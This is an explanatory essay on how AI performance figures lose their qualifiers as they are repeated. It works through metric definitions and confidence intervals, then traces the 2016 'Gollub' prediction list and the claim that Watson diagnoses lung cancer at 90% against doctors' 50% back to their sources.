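# How AI performance statistics change between their source and the viral claim

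## What a performance figure must state to mean anything

A performance figure is a number that measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task, such as 90% accuracy. Companies publish these figures when they release a product, and researchers publish them in papers. Reporters, politicians and people on social media then repeat them, but few have read the primary source, which is the first document or statement to report the measurement. The figure often changes as it is repeated. People drop the word "about", report a result on one exam paper as a result on the whole exam, or describe the handful of volunteers who sat the same test as "humans". Some of the best-known figures about AI, including the claim that IBM's Watson gets lung cancer right 90% of the time and doctors 50%, reached most of their readers through several intermediaries.

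A qualifier is a condition without which a figure is false or misleading. Most performance figures need several, and how much damage a change between the source and the viral claim does depends on which ones the figure needed.

### What "90% accurate" leaves open

A performance figure must first state the task it measures. A company might announce that its system "detects cancer" with 90% accuracy, but that could mean marking suspicious spots on a scan, sorting biopsy samples into types or picking out patients whom a doctor should call back. A good score at one of those jobs may not carry over to another. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) tells evaluators to write down what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run anything. The network, which joins nine countries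 and the European Union, explains that a precise definition limits the claims that anyone can later draw from the result.

The 90% was also measured on a particular set of cases, called the test set. If the hospital that supplied the scans removed the blurred ones, the score holds for clear scans. A benchmark is a published test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems on equal terms. Because the questions are public, they can end up in a system's training data, and the system may then score higher than it would on new questions. Evaluators call this contamination, and the network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce it.

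A performance figure must also state exactly which system it describes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, and had to match up labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before comparing them. It gives "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an example of a bare score. MATH is a family of mathematics tests, and the 0.994 applies only to one of them, MATH-500, and to one portion of that test and one scoring rule, as presented by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The date matters as much as the version. Even a correct score from 2013 is a poor guide to what AI can do now, and exposing a false claim from 2013 does not show that present systems are weak.

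The company also doesn't say in its announcement who did the measuring. Reuel and colleagues collected scores for nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% of the pairings had a score from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in just 181 cases, and their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 94 of them. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had scored, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings that another tester would need to repeat the run, and the outsiders' entries gave about 17% of them. Readers therefore usually can't check a developer's number, though this isn't evidence that the number is wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations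 are "only beginning to emerge".

### Accuracy and its relatives, with 1,000 patients

The word "accurate" in the announcement needs explaining because, in everyday speech, people use it for several different metrics. A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number.

Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. An invented system, A, raises an alarm for 45 of the 50 ill patients and misses 5. It also raises a false alarm for 95 of the 950 healthy patients and correctly passes over 855. Four metrics follow from those counts:

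- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly: (45 + 855) / 1,000 = 90%.
- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom it raises an alarm: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct: 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%.

Each of the four figures divides by a different total, or denominator: 1,000 patients for accuracy, 50 for sensitivity, 950 for specificity and 140 for the share of correct alarms. A patient flagged by this "90% accurate" system has roughly a one in three chance of being ill.

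Two more invented systems show how imprecise the word "accurate" is. System B finds only 10 of the ill patients and raises 60 false alarms. The silent system never raises an alarm.

| System | Ill patients found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| B | 10 | 60 | 90% | 20% | 94% | 14% |
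| Silent | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 100% | no alarms |

The silent system scores higher on accuracy because it is right about all 950 healthy patients out of the 1,000. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* makes the same point with a "Blind Cardiologist" who looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, without seeing the recordings. Knowing that about 2% of people have the condition, the cardiologist diagnoses a random 2% of patients and is 96.1% accurate. Specialists know about this problem, but the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics observes in its practice recommendations, *Common performance metrics in AI*, that the field still tends to report accuracy for rare conditions, which may partly explain why systems do worse in real clinics than in publications.

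Sensitivity and specificity hold fairly steady when a test moves from one population to another, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In a group of 1,000 people, 82% of the alarms are correct if half the group has the condition, but only 19% are if 5% have it. A developer who, for convenience, tests on equal numbers of ill and healthy people can therefore report a much higher share of correct alarms than the same test would achieve in screening, where few people have the condition.

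The metrics can also differ widely in real data. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses results from 2,162 men who had a blood-based test for prostate cancer and then a biopsy. At the chosen cut-off, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer and 1,400 of the 1,663 without it. Its sensitivity was therefore 98% and its specificity 16%. Only 26% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy, calculated from the same counts, was 35%. A headline writer could cite the study for any of these four figures. The figures also change with the cut-off, and a stricter one lowered sensitivity to 72% and raised specificity to 57%.

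The most common mistake is to confuse a test's sensitivity with the chance that a positive result is correct. People who are told that 86% of prostate cancer patients test positive readily conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer, an error that *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* takes as its starting point. But the 86% is a percentage of people with cancer. Working out what percentage of people who test positive have cancer also requires knowing the test's specificity and how common the disease is.

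### What 50 cases can show

A score on a test set is an estimate, and a different sample of cases would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions with every score, along with the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from sample to sample. For a share p of correct answers on n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

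For 90% on 50 cases that gives 81.7% to 98.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this formula is unsafe on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down at the edges: a system that answers all 50 cases correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if no doubt remained. One of the replacements that they recommend is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

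(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 45 correct answers out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval is 78.6% to 95.7%. With 4,500 out of 5,000, it is 89.1% to 90.8%, almost the same as the usual formula gives. "90% accurate" on 50 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of one in five or one in twenty. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. People often misread it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

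A figure from a large test may be based on only a small share of the cases. System A was tested on 1,000 patients, but its 90% sensitivity was calculated from only the 50 who were ill, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 78.6% to 95.7%.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten questions about one passage, or ten scans of one patient, carry less information than ten unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for such grouping on a reading test called DROP, the standard error tripled. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals above concern the wider population. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence doesn't show which would do better on similar new ones.

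This arithmetic does not account for how the cases were chosen. If all 5,000 scans came from one hospital, the range of 89.1% to 90.8% is a precise estimate only for patients like that hospital's.

### Better than which humans?

A comparison between AI and people needs a human baseline that states the people's score, who they were and what they were allowed to use. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test conditions alone can change that score. They put 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks, to 153 people and 20 AI models. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. In the main online study, human accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than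 people in the first condition, and six scored higher than people in the second. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so whether most models outperformed humans depended on the conditions under which the humans were tested.

Kang and colleagues recommend the unhurried condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. Their participants could not zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark built around small details in large images, the participants scored 60.6% at best, compared with 98.95% for people in the benchmark's own report. The comparison is rough because the newer study used a sample of 96 items and reduced the answer options to two. Most benchmark papers don't give readers enough information to explain such a gap. Of the 101 that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline,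 and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

For comparisons with human performance, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any difference between their test and the AI's. If there is no human comparison, it calls for an explanation.

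### Tracing a figure to its source

Suppose the company's original report included every qualifier but a slide made three years later has none. The texts in between, each relying on an earlier one, form a citation chain. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced such chains for two claims from outside AI, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents that made one of these claims or were cited in support of it. Only about 1.5% of the cited documents contained original data. Between 30% and 40% of the citation paths ended in a document that didn't contain the number.

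Their method works just as well on a single claim. The tracer starts with the version in circulation, follows the citations back source by source, and searches separately for the earliest dated statement. On the web, a dated archive copy is better evidence than the date printed on a page, which the owner can change. The earliest statement may not be the one that spread. Puy and colleagues' oldest primary source for the 40% is a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, which only one document in their collection cites. L'vovich was writing only about grain, and he projected that, on his assumptions, irrigated land would have to supply 40% of it by 2000.

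The next step is to compare the wordings in order of date. Puy and colleagues recorded whether each text gave its number as a flat fact, an approximation, an upper or lower limit or part of a range. In 9% of the paths, a hedged number became a flat fact with no new data behind it ("approximately 70%" became "70%"), and in about 8% the reverse happened. Some authors also changed the meaning, turning water *withdrawn*, part of which flows back, into water *consumed*, which does not. The method comes from work on citation networks by the medical researcher Greenberg, who described the extreme case as "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone". *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for a lung operation, quotes this phrase and applies it to its own field.

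The tracer also looks for corrections at the source and at each outlet that repeated the claim, because correcting the original page does not change existing copies.

Throughout, the tracer has to separate what the documents establish from what he or she infers. If two articles share an odd phrase and one appeared a week later, the documents establish the shared phrase and the dates. The tracer may infer, perhaps strongly, that the later writer copied the earlier one, but both writers may have used a press release that is no longer available.

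Failing to find a number's origin does not prove that it had none. Speakers say things at conferences that nobody records, and companies take pages down. Puy and colleagues traced the citations behind two figures, that irrigation accounts for 40% of grain production and 70% of water withdrawals, and 11% of the citation paths ended in documents they could not obtain. They allowed that solid support for the figures might exist and have spread informally, so they recalculated both from the available data. Irrigation's share ranged from 18% to 50% for grain and from 45% to 90% for water withdrawals. The familiar figures fall inside those ranges, so they are possible, but they are far more precise than the data can support.

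## The 2016 post that spread four AI claims around the world

In the spring of 2016 people began to pass round a list of predictions about technology, on Facebook, on blogs and by email. It opens with the bankruptcy of Kodak, the photographic company, and warns that carmakers, insurers, coal companies and lawyers will soon go the same way. One short passage has the label "Artificial Intelligence". It reports that a machine had defeated the world's top player of the board game Go, a decade ahead of expectations, and it forecasts 90% fewer lawyers. It also makes these four claims:

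- Watson, IBM's question-answering system, gives basic legal advice with 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for humans.
- Watson helps nurses diagnose cancer and is "4 time more accurate than human nurses".
- Facebook has software that recognises faces better than humans do.
- Computers will become more intelligent than humans in 2030.

The post gives no source for any of the four claims. The first three are in the present tense, so they describe AI in 2016, but nobody could check them without knowing the task, the test set and the people in the comparison. The cancer claim may also be arithmetically impossible. If a nurse is right 30% of the time, a system four times as accurate would have to be right 120% of the time. The writer may have meant that Watson made a quarter as many mistakes, or the line may be a garbled version of the older claim about Watson and lung cancer. The forecast for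 2030 could turn out to be right even without a source, but it is hard to score because it doesn't define "more intelligent".

### Udo Gollub's notes from Berlin

The best surviving text is probably *A really inspiring post written by Udo Gollub* (Gollub, 2017), a blogger's repost from Gollub's Facebook profile. It begins "I just went to the Singularity University summit". Singularity University is a Silicon Valley organisation that runs courses and conferences on fast-changing technologies. It held its first German summit in Berlin on 20 and 21 April 2016, with more than 650 people attending, according to *Meeting creative masterminds and technology enthusiasts* (Kidd, 2016). In *Hyping the future* (2018), the German broadcaster DW wrote that the annual Berlin event "propagates the worldview" of the organisation's founders and staff.

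The best evidence that Gollub wrote the list is that he runs 17 Minute Languages, a company that sells language courses. Near the end of the list, the writer mentions having "already released our software in Indonesia" and promises a free English app for children in Africa, which would be strange in a set of predictions unless the writer sold language software. The English also looks like a German speaker's. "Suaheli" is the German spelling of Swahili, "1,2 million" has a German decimal comma, and the writer uses "until 2020" instead of "by 2020", an easy mistake for a German speaker because *bis* can mean both.

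Others identified Gollub early on. On 22 June 2016 a blogger posted the list as *The Future Is Here* (2016), after receiving it by email with no name on it. She gave the address of a post on Gollub's Facebook page and added that it "looks like Udo Gollub is the author, but not sure". The website TheCoverage.my also named him, in an article that survives in a repost called *This man's spoke at Singularity University about the future of tech*. The site reported up to a thousand shares and complained that others were copying the text without credit.

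The original Facebook post has not resurfaced, so its date and exact wording remain uncertain. The evidence strongly suggests that Gollub wrote it, but this is not confirmed. He may not have come up with the claims himself, since he presents them as "key learnings" from a conference. Singularity University was telling the Kodak story before he heard it. In the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015), a speaker from the organisation says Kodak had 140,000 employees in 1996, whereas Gollub says it had 170,000 in 1998. A speaker in Berlin may also have given the Watson percentages, but no document confirms this.

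The earliest dated copy found, *Consider this as you amble into the sunset on your Zimmer frame*, is from 20 May 2016, a month after the summit. The blogger credits the summit but names no author. The text already differs from Gollub's. In this copy, Watson helps nurses diagnose cancer "four times more accurately than doctors", and the note that the legal advice covers only basic matters is missing.

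This copy has the earliest date, but its wording is probably not the original. The English is smoother, and an editor is more likely to have changed "90% less laywyers" to "90% fewer generalist lawyers" than the reverse. A copy from September, *Into the Future* (Gollub, 2016), also refers to doctors and generalist lawyers, but it includes Gollub's name, the opening about the summit, the limit to basic legal advice and the software in Indonesia. Both copies therefore seem to descend from an edited version made before 20 May. If so, doctors replaced nurses in the cancer claim in less than a month.

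### How the list acquired other authors

By 9 June 2016 a trade-union website in the Philippines had posted the list as *Future projections* (Goldman, 2016), under the name of Robert M. Goldman, a physician who co-founded and chairs the American Academy of Anti-Aging Medicine. This version lacks the sentence about attending the summit and ends just before the lines about language software, the two passages that point to Gollub. It keeps "I spoke to a lot of engineers from Volkswagen and Audi", so a reader would assume that Goldman had spoken to them. The copies don't show who made the cuts, or whether that person knew where the text came from.

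Goldman's name then spread with the list. Dino's Storage referred readers of *What Lies Ahead* to Goldman's website, WorldHealth.net, for more information. Another blogger credited Goldman and Berman in *Welcome to the Dawn of the 4th Industrial Revolution*, relying on an acquaintance's word. *Peoria Magazine* printed the opening about Kodak as a quotation from Goldman.

In 2017 a third candidate appeared. Somebody replaced the Kodak story with a new opening, in which the head of Daimler Benz tells an interviewer that his competitors are no longer other car companies but Tesla, Google, Apple and Amazon. The rest of the post then reads as part of the interview. Some copies name him. *How the world will look over 20 years*, for example, has the heading "Predictions of Dieter Zetsche, CEO Mercedes-Benz".

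The editing was careless. *Robots and Your Job*, one of the Daimler versions, drops the words "I spoke to" from the sentence about the engineers but keeps the semicolon that followed them: "Many engineers from Volkswagen and Audi; are completely terrified of Tesla." It also keeps the software releases in Indonesia, and the supposed head of Mercedes sees "enormous potential if we give the English app for free".

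The fact-checking site TruthOrFiction investigated the Daimler story in *An Interesting Talk by the Head of Daimler Benz* and labelled it an inaccurate attribution. It compared the list with Zetsche's remarks to shareholders in May 2017. He had said that Daimler did not see electric drive and combustion engines as contradictory and was strengthening both, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that most car companies may go bankrupt. His remarks on AI were closer to the list. He said that computers could already make medical diagnoses and formulate legal arguments, but the passage TruthOrFiction quotes contains no percentages.

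TruthOrFiction correctly found that Zetsche never made the predictions, but its check was incomplete. It named Goldman as the author and June 2016 as the first appearance, but the copy of 20 May is older. It didn't mention Gollub or test the AI figures, including the claim that Watson was 90% accurate.

On 25 August 2017 the Australian advertising magazine B&T published *By 2030 Computers Will Be Smarter Than Humans*, which attributed 20 predictions to Ross Honeywill, a social scientist. Nearly all of them were from the list. They probably came from one of the Daimler versions, because they include details found in those versions but not in Gollub's text, such as an accident rate in miles with the kilometres in brackets. It isn't clear whether Honeywill offered the predictions as his own or the magazine assumed they were his.

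Two weeks later the list appeared in a medical journal, *Surgical Neurology International*, as *A View of the Future from Mercedes Benz* (Ausman, 2017). James Ausman, the journal's emeritus editor-in-chief, explains that "a friend sent me this summary of a talk". The journal received the piece on 10 August and accepted it the same day. Someone edited the text before publication. The cancer claim now reads "4 times more accurate[ly] than human nurses", and there are reference numbers beside the passages on the Tricorder, a proposed hand-held diagnostic device, and on growing plants without soil. The cancer claim has no reference, although a medical journal was better placed to question it than most of the others.

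### The versions line by line

The list also spread in translation. A Spanish version, Producción Animal's *El destino*, includes the Daimler opening and the 90% figure for legal advice. Geofumadas' *Welcome to the exponential era* seems to have been translated into Spanish and back into English, since it contains the phrase "parking beaches", a literal translation of *playas de estacionamiento* (car parks). The table compares eight versions on the four AI claims and, for contrast, on one prediction about cars.

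| Version | Credited to | Legal advice | Cancer diagnosis | Faces | Computers pass humans | Electric cars mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gollub, Facebook text | Udo Gollub | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, nurses | yes | in 2030 | "until 2020" |
| *Consider this as you amble into the sunset on your Zimmer frame* | the summit | 90% v 70% | 4 times, doctors | yes | by 2030 | around and after 2020 |
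| Goldman | Robert Goldman | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, nurses | yes | by 2030 | not until 2020 |
| Gollub, September 2016 copy | Udo Gollub | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, doctors | yes | by 2030 | around and after 2020 |
| B&T | Ross Honeywill | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, nurses | missing | by 2030 | by 2025 |
| Ausman | head of Daimler | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, nurses | yes | in 2030 | about 2020 |
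| *How the world will look over 20 years* | Dieter Zetsche | no figures | missing | missing | in 2030 | about 2020 |
| Geofumadas | an unnamed attendee | 90% v 70%, basic matters | 4 times, nurses | yes | in 2030 | in 2020 |

Four more copies repeat Gollub's AI passage almost word for word, which makes twelve in all. Eleven give the 90% and 70% figures and the "four times", and all twelve give 2030. Two leave out the claim about faces, but none changes any of the AI numbers. These twelve are copies that still turn up in searches, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the many others that must have existed.

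Other numbers did change. In the Geofumadas version, the share of goods that 3D printers will make by 2027 rose from 10% to 20%, and the date of the summit moved to April 2017. In B&T's version, the car industry reaches its "inflection point" by 2025, whereas Gollub expected disruption to start around 2020. The electric-car prediction changed most often, probably because each editor had to fix Gollub's "until 2020". Most of them guessed that he meant "by" or "about". In Goldman's version, the fix reversed the meaning, so that electric cars "won't become mainstream until 2020".

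Some dates shifted because later copies kept the original wording. In 2016, Gollub expected new smartphones to have 3D scanning "at the end of this year". *A talk by the Head of Daimler Benz*, which a blogger posted on 15 December 2017, repeats the phrase, so the predicted date becomes the end of 2017.

When the speaker changed, the AI percentages stayed the same and only some of the dates changed. The percentages probably survived because an editor can see that a sentence is bad English, or that American readers want miles, but has no grounds for changing 90% to 85%. Their consistency therefore doesn't show that anyone had checked them. The two changes that affected the AI claims were in the wording. One blogger left out that the claim covered only basic legal advice, and an editor replaced nurses with doctors, perhaps because doctors normally diagnose cancer. Outperforming doctors is a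 much bigger claim, and no new measurement was given to support it.

### What a famous name or a journal page adds

Readers who doubt the 90% figure will probably ask who said it, and the Daimler versions name an impressive source, Zetsche. But the figure's reliability depends on who measured it, and Zetsche's position would have given him no special knowledge of legal advice or cancer diagnosis. His name may also have helped because the head of a car company seems to be admitting something against his own interest when he predicts that most car companies will go bankrupt, and readers may then trust him on other subjects. The same prediction would be just an opinion if it came from a seller of language courses. TruthOrFiction left open whether somebody added Daimler by mistake or to make the list more credible.

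Gollub's role was similarly exaggerated, though to a lesser degree. He wrote that he "went to" the summit, but the headline of TheCoverage.my's article said he spoke at it.

The journal gave the list a volume number, a permanent identifier and a citation. It accepted the piece the day it was submitted, which left little time for outside review, and Ausman doesn't claim to have verified anything. He passes on what his friend sent and asks what neurosurgery will be like by 2030. But in another paper's references, his piece would look like any other journal article. A writer could cite it for Watson's accuracy, and the citation chain would end in a document with no data, as many of the chains for the irrigation figures do.

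At least one publisher, Asian Beacon, added a warning. Its *Welcome to the Exponential Age*, which credits Gollub, includes a note that the predictions are extrapolations from technology trends and that "Nothing here is definitive". The warning suits the forecast about 2030 but not the claims about Watson and Facebook, which describe what software could already do in 2016. A reader could check those claims only by finding the tests behind them.

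## Watson and lung cancer: 90% against 50%

The claim that Watson gets lung cancer right 90% of the time and doctors 50% is three years older than Gollub's list. It dates from a press event in New York on 8 February 2013, where IBM launched the first commercial products based on Watson, the system that had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions two years earlier. IBM's partners were the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering and WellPoint, then the second-largest health insurer in the US. Most versions of the claim attribute it to WellPoint's chief medical officer, Samuel Nussbaum.

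The partners' joint press release, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, contains neither percentage. It describes a product that would suggest treatments for people with cancer, starting with lung cancer, and two products for utilization management, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment that a doctor has requested. The only error rate in the release is for diagnosis in general. According to unnamed studies, one patient in five gets a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, which would make doctors right about 80% of the time. Bloomberg's report on the same event, *IBM's Watson Turned Into Cloud Products With WellPoint Help* (2013), gives no accuracy figure, although one passage is headed "More Accuracy".

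According to the Bloomberg report, accuracy mattered to WellPoint because the insurer planned to make money by helping doctors make more accurate treatment decisions, spending less time on approvals and selling the product to other insurers. WellPoint, Nussbaum's employer, was also the only reseller of the cancer product he was talking about, as the news site Telecare Aware noted in *IBM Watson's open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*.

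### Two versions of the Forbes article

The percentages spread through a Forbes article published on the day of the event. In Telecare Aware's summary, Nussbaum says that doctors and other providers get half of their lung cancer treatment decisions right, and that Watson can get 90% right. A student's summary of the same article a week later, *Blog #3 "IBM's Watson Gets Its First Piece Of Business In Healthcare"* (2013), gives both percentages without linking them to lung cancer, and adds, "For cancer diagnoses Watson is not up to the level."

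Forbes probably revised the article in between, because reposts differ in the same way. In what seems to be the earlier version, Watson reaches 90% after training in a medical specialty. In the later one, the 90% applies to utilization management, and Watson is still well short of 90% in diagnosing cancer. The reposts don't show who asked for the change. If Forbes did revise the article, the student's post shows that the revision was made by 15 February.

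The later version no longer supports the claim that Watson outperformed doctors on lung cancer. But it still puts Watson's 90% next to a figure of 50% for health professionals, and a reader would naturally assume that both figures came from the same test.

The claim changed again in *Paging Dr. Watson! IBM Puts Its AI to Work in Healthcare* (2013), which the technology site SiliconANGLE published on 18 February. The article credits Nussbaum with saying that Watson can help professionals make accurate treatment decisions 90% of the time. This applies the 90% to doctors who use Watson rather than to Watson itself. The article also describes the 50% as the "success rate" of hospitals and leaves lung cancer out of the claim.

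### How treatment became diagnosis

The British edition of *Wired* published the version furthest removed from the event. Its article, which survives in a repost, is headlined *IBM's Watson is better at diagnosing cancer than human doctors*. In it, "Samuel Nessbaum" claims that "in tests" Watson's "successful diagnosis rate" for lung cancer is 90%, compared with 50% for human doctors. *Wired* doesn't name a source for this, but it probably used the earlier *Forbes* version, which had the same speaker, disease and percentages.

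Diagnosing lung cancer means working out whether a patient has it, and of what type. Doctors decide on treatment afterwards, choosing between surgery, drugs and other options. A test of diagnosis has to include people without cancer to count false alarms, but a test of treatment advice can use cancer patients alone. Even if Watson had scored 90% on treatment decisions, the score would not measure how well it could detect the disease.

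The headline omits the word "lung", which is in the text, so the claim covers all cancers. It also omits "claimed", so a company's statement about its own product reads as fact. But the article correctly describes what a doctor would get back from Watson as "a series of suggested treatment options".

A year earlier, Lori Beer, the executive in charge of WellPoint's Watson project, had told Arvidson (2012), in *Watson and the Amazing Techno-Savvy Dream Coat*, that the "first focus is on treatment, not diagnosis". But IBM made it easy to think that Watson diagnosed cancer. Its slide presentation (IBM, 2013) called the cancer product the "Oncology Diagnosis and Treatment Advisor", and the press release for the launch opened with the number of patients who get a wrong diagnosis. Journalists who attended later talks made the same mistake. In June, SiliconANGLE's *The Watson Healthcare Revolution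 Begins #IBM Edge 2013* (2013) described oncologists using Watson "as a diagnostic tool".

Readers with better reason than most to check the diagnosis version then repeated it. Peskin, a physician and associate clinical professor of medicine, quoted the *Wired* headline in a column for a managed care magazine, introducing it with "Indeed". Business Insider's *IBM's Watson Supercomputer May Soon Be The Best Doctor In The World* left out the percentages but reported that WellPoint "has claimed" Watson is significantly better than doctors at diagnosing lung cancer. This is more careful than the *Wired* headline because it attributes the claim to a seller, but it still names the wrong task.

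| Version | Task | Whose score is 90% | Whose score is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering press release | suggesting cancer treatments | no figure | no figure |
| Telecare Aware, from Forbes | treatment decisions in lung cancer | Watson | providers |
| Student's summary, from Forbes | decisions, with cancer diagnosis excluded | Watson | health professionals |
| SiliconANGLE, 18 February | treatment decisions | professionals helped by Watson | hospitals |
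| *Wired* UK | diagnosing lung cancer | Watson, "in tests" | human doctors |
| Business Insider | diagnosing lung cancer | no figure | no figure |

Confusion about whether Watson diagnosed cancer lasted for years. In 2017 Andrew Norden of IBM's Watson Health division said of the cancer product, "It's not making a diagnosis." The technology site Slashdot published his remark under the headline *IBM Says Watson Health's AI Is Getting Really Good at Diagnosing Cancer*.

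### What Watson could do with lung cancer in 2013

*Wired*'s "in tests" suggests that someone had scored Watson and a group of doctors on the same cases. No such study appears in the press release or in the reports on the event. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, its staff were still training Watson, starting with 1,500 lung cancer cases, and two medical practices were about to begin testing the product. *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract presented by the three partners, describes a lung cancer prototype built with "manufactured and anonymized patient cases", which means some of the patients were invented.

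Four months after the launch, *The future of health care could be elementary with Watson* (2013), published in CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported that Watson was still training on hypothetical lung cancer cases. Craig Thompson, the head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, expected that stage to finish by the end of the year, after which Watson would start on real patient files. He said Watson had to learn, for example, that "suspicious of lung cancer" in a radiology report doesn't mean that the patient has lung cancer, and that a father's lung cancer in the family history isn't the patient's own. Thompson rated Watson "as good as our fellows", meaning the hospital's doctors in specialist training. That is high praise, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Watson was already far ahead of doctors in general.

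Nussbaum gave a different account the same month. SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013) reports him as saying the hospital was already using Watson to treat patients. Even by this account, Watson had been live for only about three months and doctors had used it in "a few cases" of breast and lung cancer. A few cases can't establish a rate of 90%. If Watson had answered nine out of ten cases correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would be 60% to 98%.

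The partners may have run an unpublished test on their training cases. To interpret such a test, a reader would need to know whether Watson had already seen those cases and what counted as a correct answer. IBM's chief medical scientist, Martin Kohn, told Arvidson that Watson would offer a doctor "eight or nine things", each with a level of confidence. An examiner could require Watson's first suggestion to be right, or could give credit if the right treatment appeared anywhere on the list. The second rule would produce a much higher score. If the specialists who had trained Watson also decided which treatment was right, the score would measure how well Watson had learned their preferences.

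### A 90% from utilization management

The later Forbes version says the 90% came from utilization management, which is plausible because WellPoint had more experience using Watson for that. According to Arvidson, the insurer began a pilot in December 2011 in which Watson and its nurses reviewed the same requests in parallel. If Watson recommended against a treatment, a person looked at the case again. By the launch, Watson had worked through more than 25,000 test scenarios and 1,500 real cases, and nurses had spent over 14,700 hours training it.

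Elizabeth Bigham, who ran WellPoint's health technology strategy, later explained in Fierce Healthcare's *WellPoint* that Watson compared a doctor's request with the insurer's medical policies and clinical guidelines. It then gave an opinion on whether the request met the criteria or the insurer needed more information. An accurate decision here is one that applies WellPoint's rules correctly. The rules may reflect good medicine, but applying them is a much narrower task than choosing a patient's treatment, because the doctor has already chosen one. At the time of the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *WellPoint uses Watson to speed up pre-approval process* reported that WellPoint and IBM officials said Watson wouldn't make clinical decisions.

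A score of 90% may not have been good for this task. Beer told Arvidson that WellPoint already approved more than 90% of requests, so a program that approved every request would match the final decision more than 90% of the time. Whether this applies to Watson's 90% depends on the mix of requests in the test set, which none of the reports gives. The score was no achievement if WellPoint used its everyday mix, but it could have been impressive if WellPoint picked difficult cases or equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

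One passage in the Forbes article suggests how an insurance figure could have become a cancer figure. Business Insider quotes Forbes as reporting that Watson had analysed 605,000 pieces of medical evidence and 25,000 training cases, with 14,700 "clinician hours" spent improving its accuracy. In the Memorial Sloan Kettering release, the medical evidence is part of the cancer project, but the training cases and clinician hours are part of utilization management. Forbes combined the two projects into one description of Watson. It may have done the same with the 90%, or Nussbaum may have moved between the two projects as he spoke. Without a recording of the event, it is impossible to tell whether Forbes or Nussbaum introduced the error.

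### Where the 50% may come from

Nussbaum had quoted a similar figure more than four years earlier. In *Improving Health Care Quality* (2008), his written testimony to the US Senate finance committee, he stated that established guidelines "are only followed 55% of the time". His footnote cites *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003) by McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research organisation RAND.

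McGlynn and colleagues telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 American metropolitan areas, asked about their health care and, with their consent, copied two years of their medical records. They checked the records against 439 indicators of good care for 30 conditions and preventive care. Participants had received 54.9% of recommended care (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 55.5%).

The denominator here is the number of recommended services, not patients or decisions. Suppose 100 patients are each due ten services, and doctors provide 550 of the 1,000. The result is 55% whether 55 patients got everything and 45 got nothing, or half the patients got five services and the other half got six. In the first case, 55% of patients received all their recommended care, and in the second, nobody did. The percentage also doesn't measure how often doctors chose wrongly, since a patient can miss a recommended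 service because nobody arranged it or because the patient never turned up.

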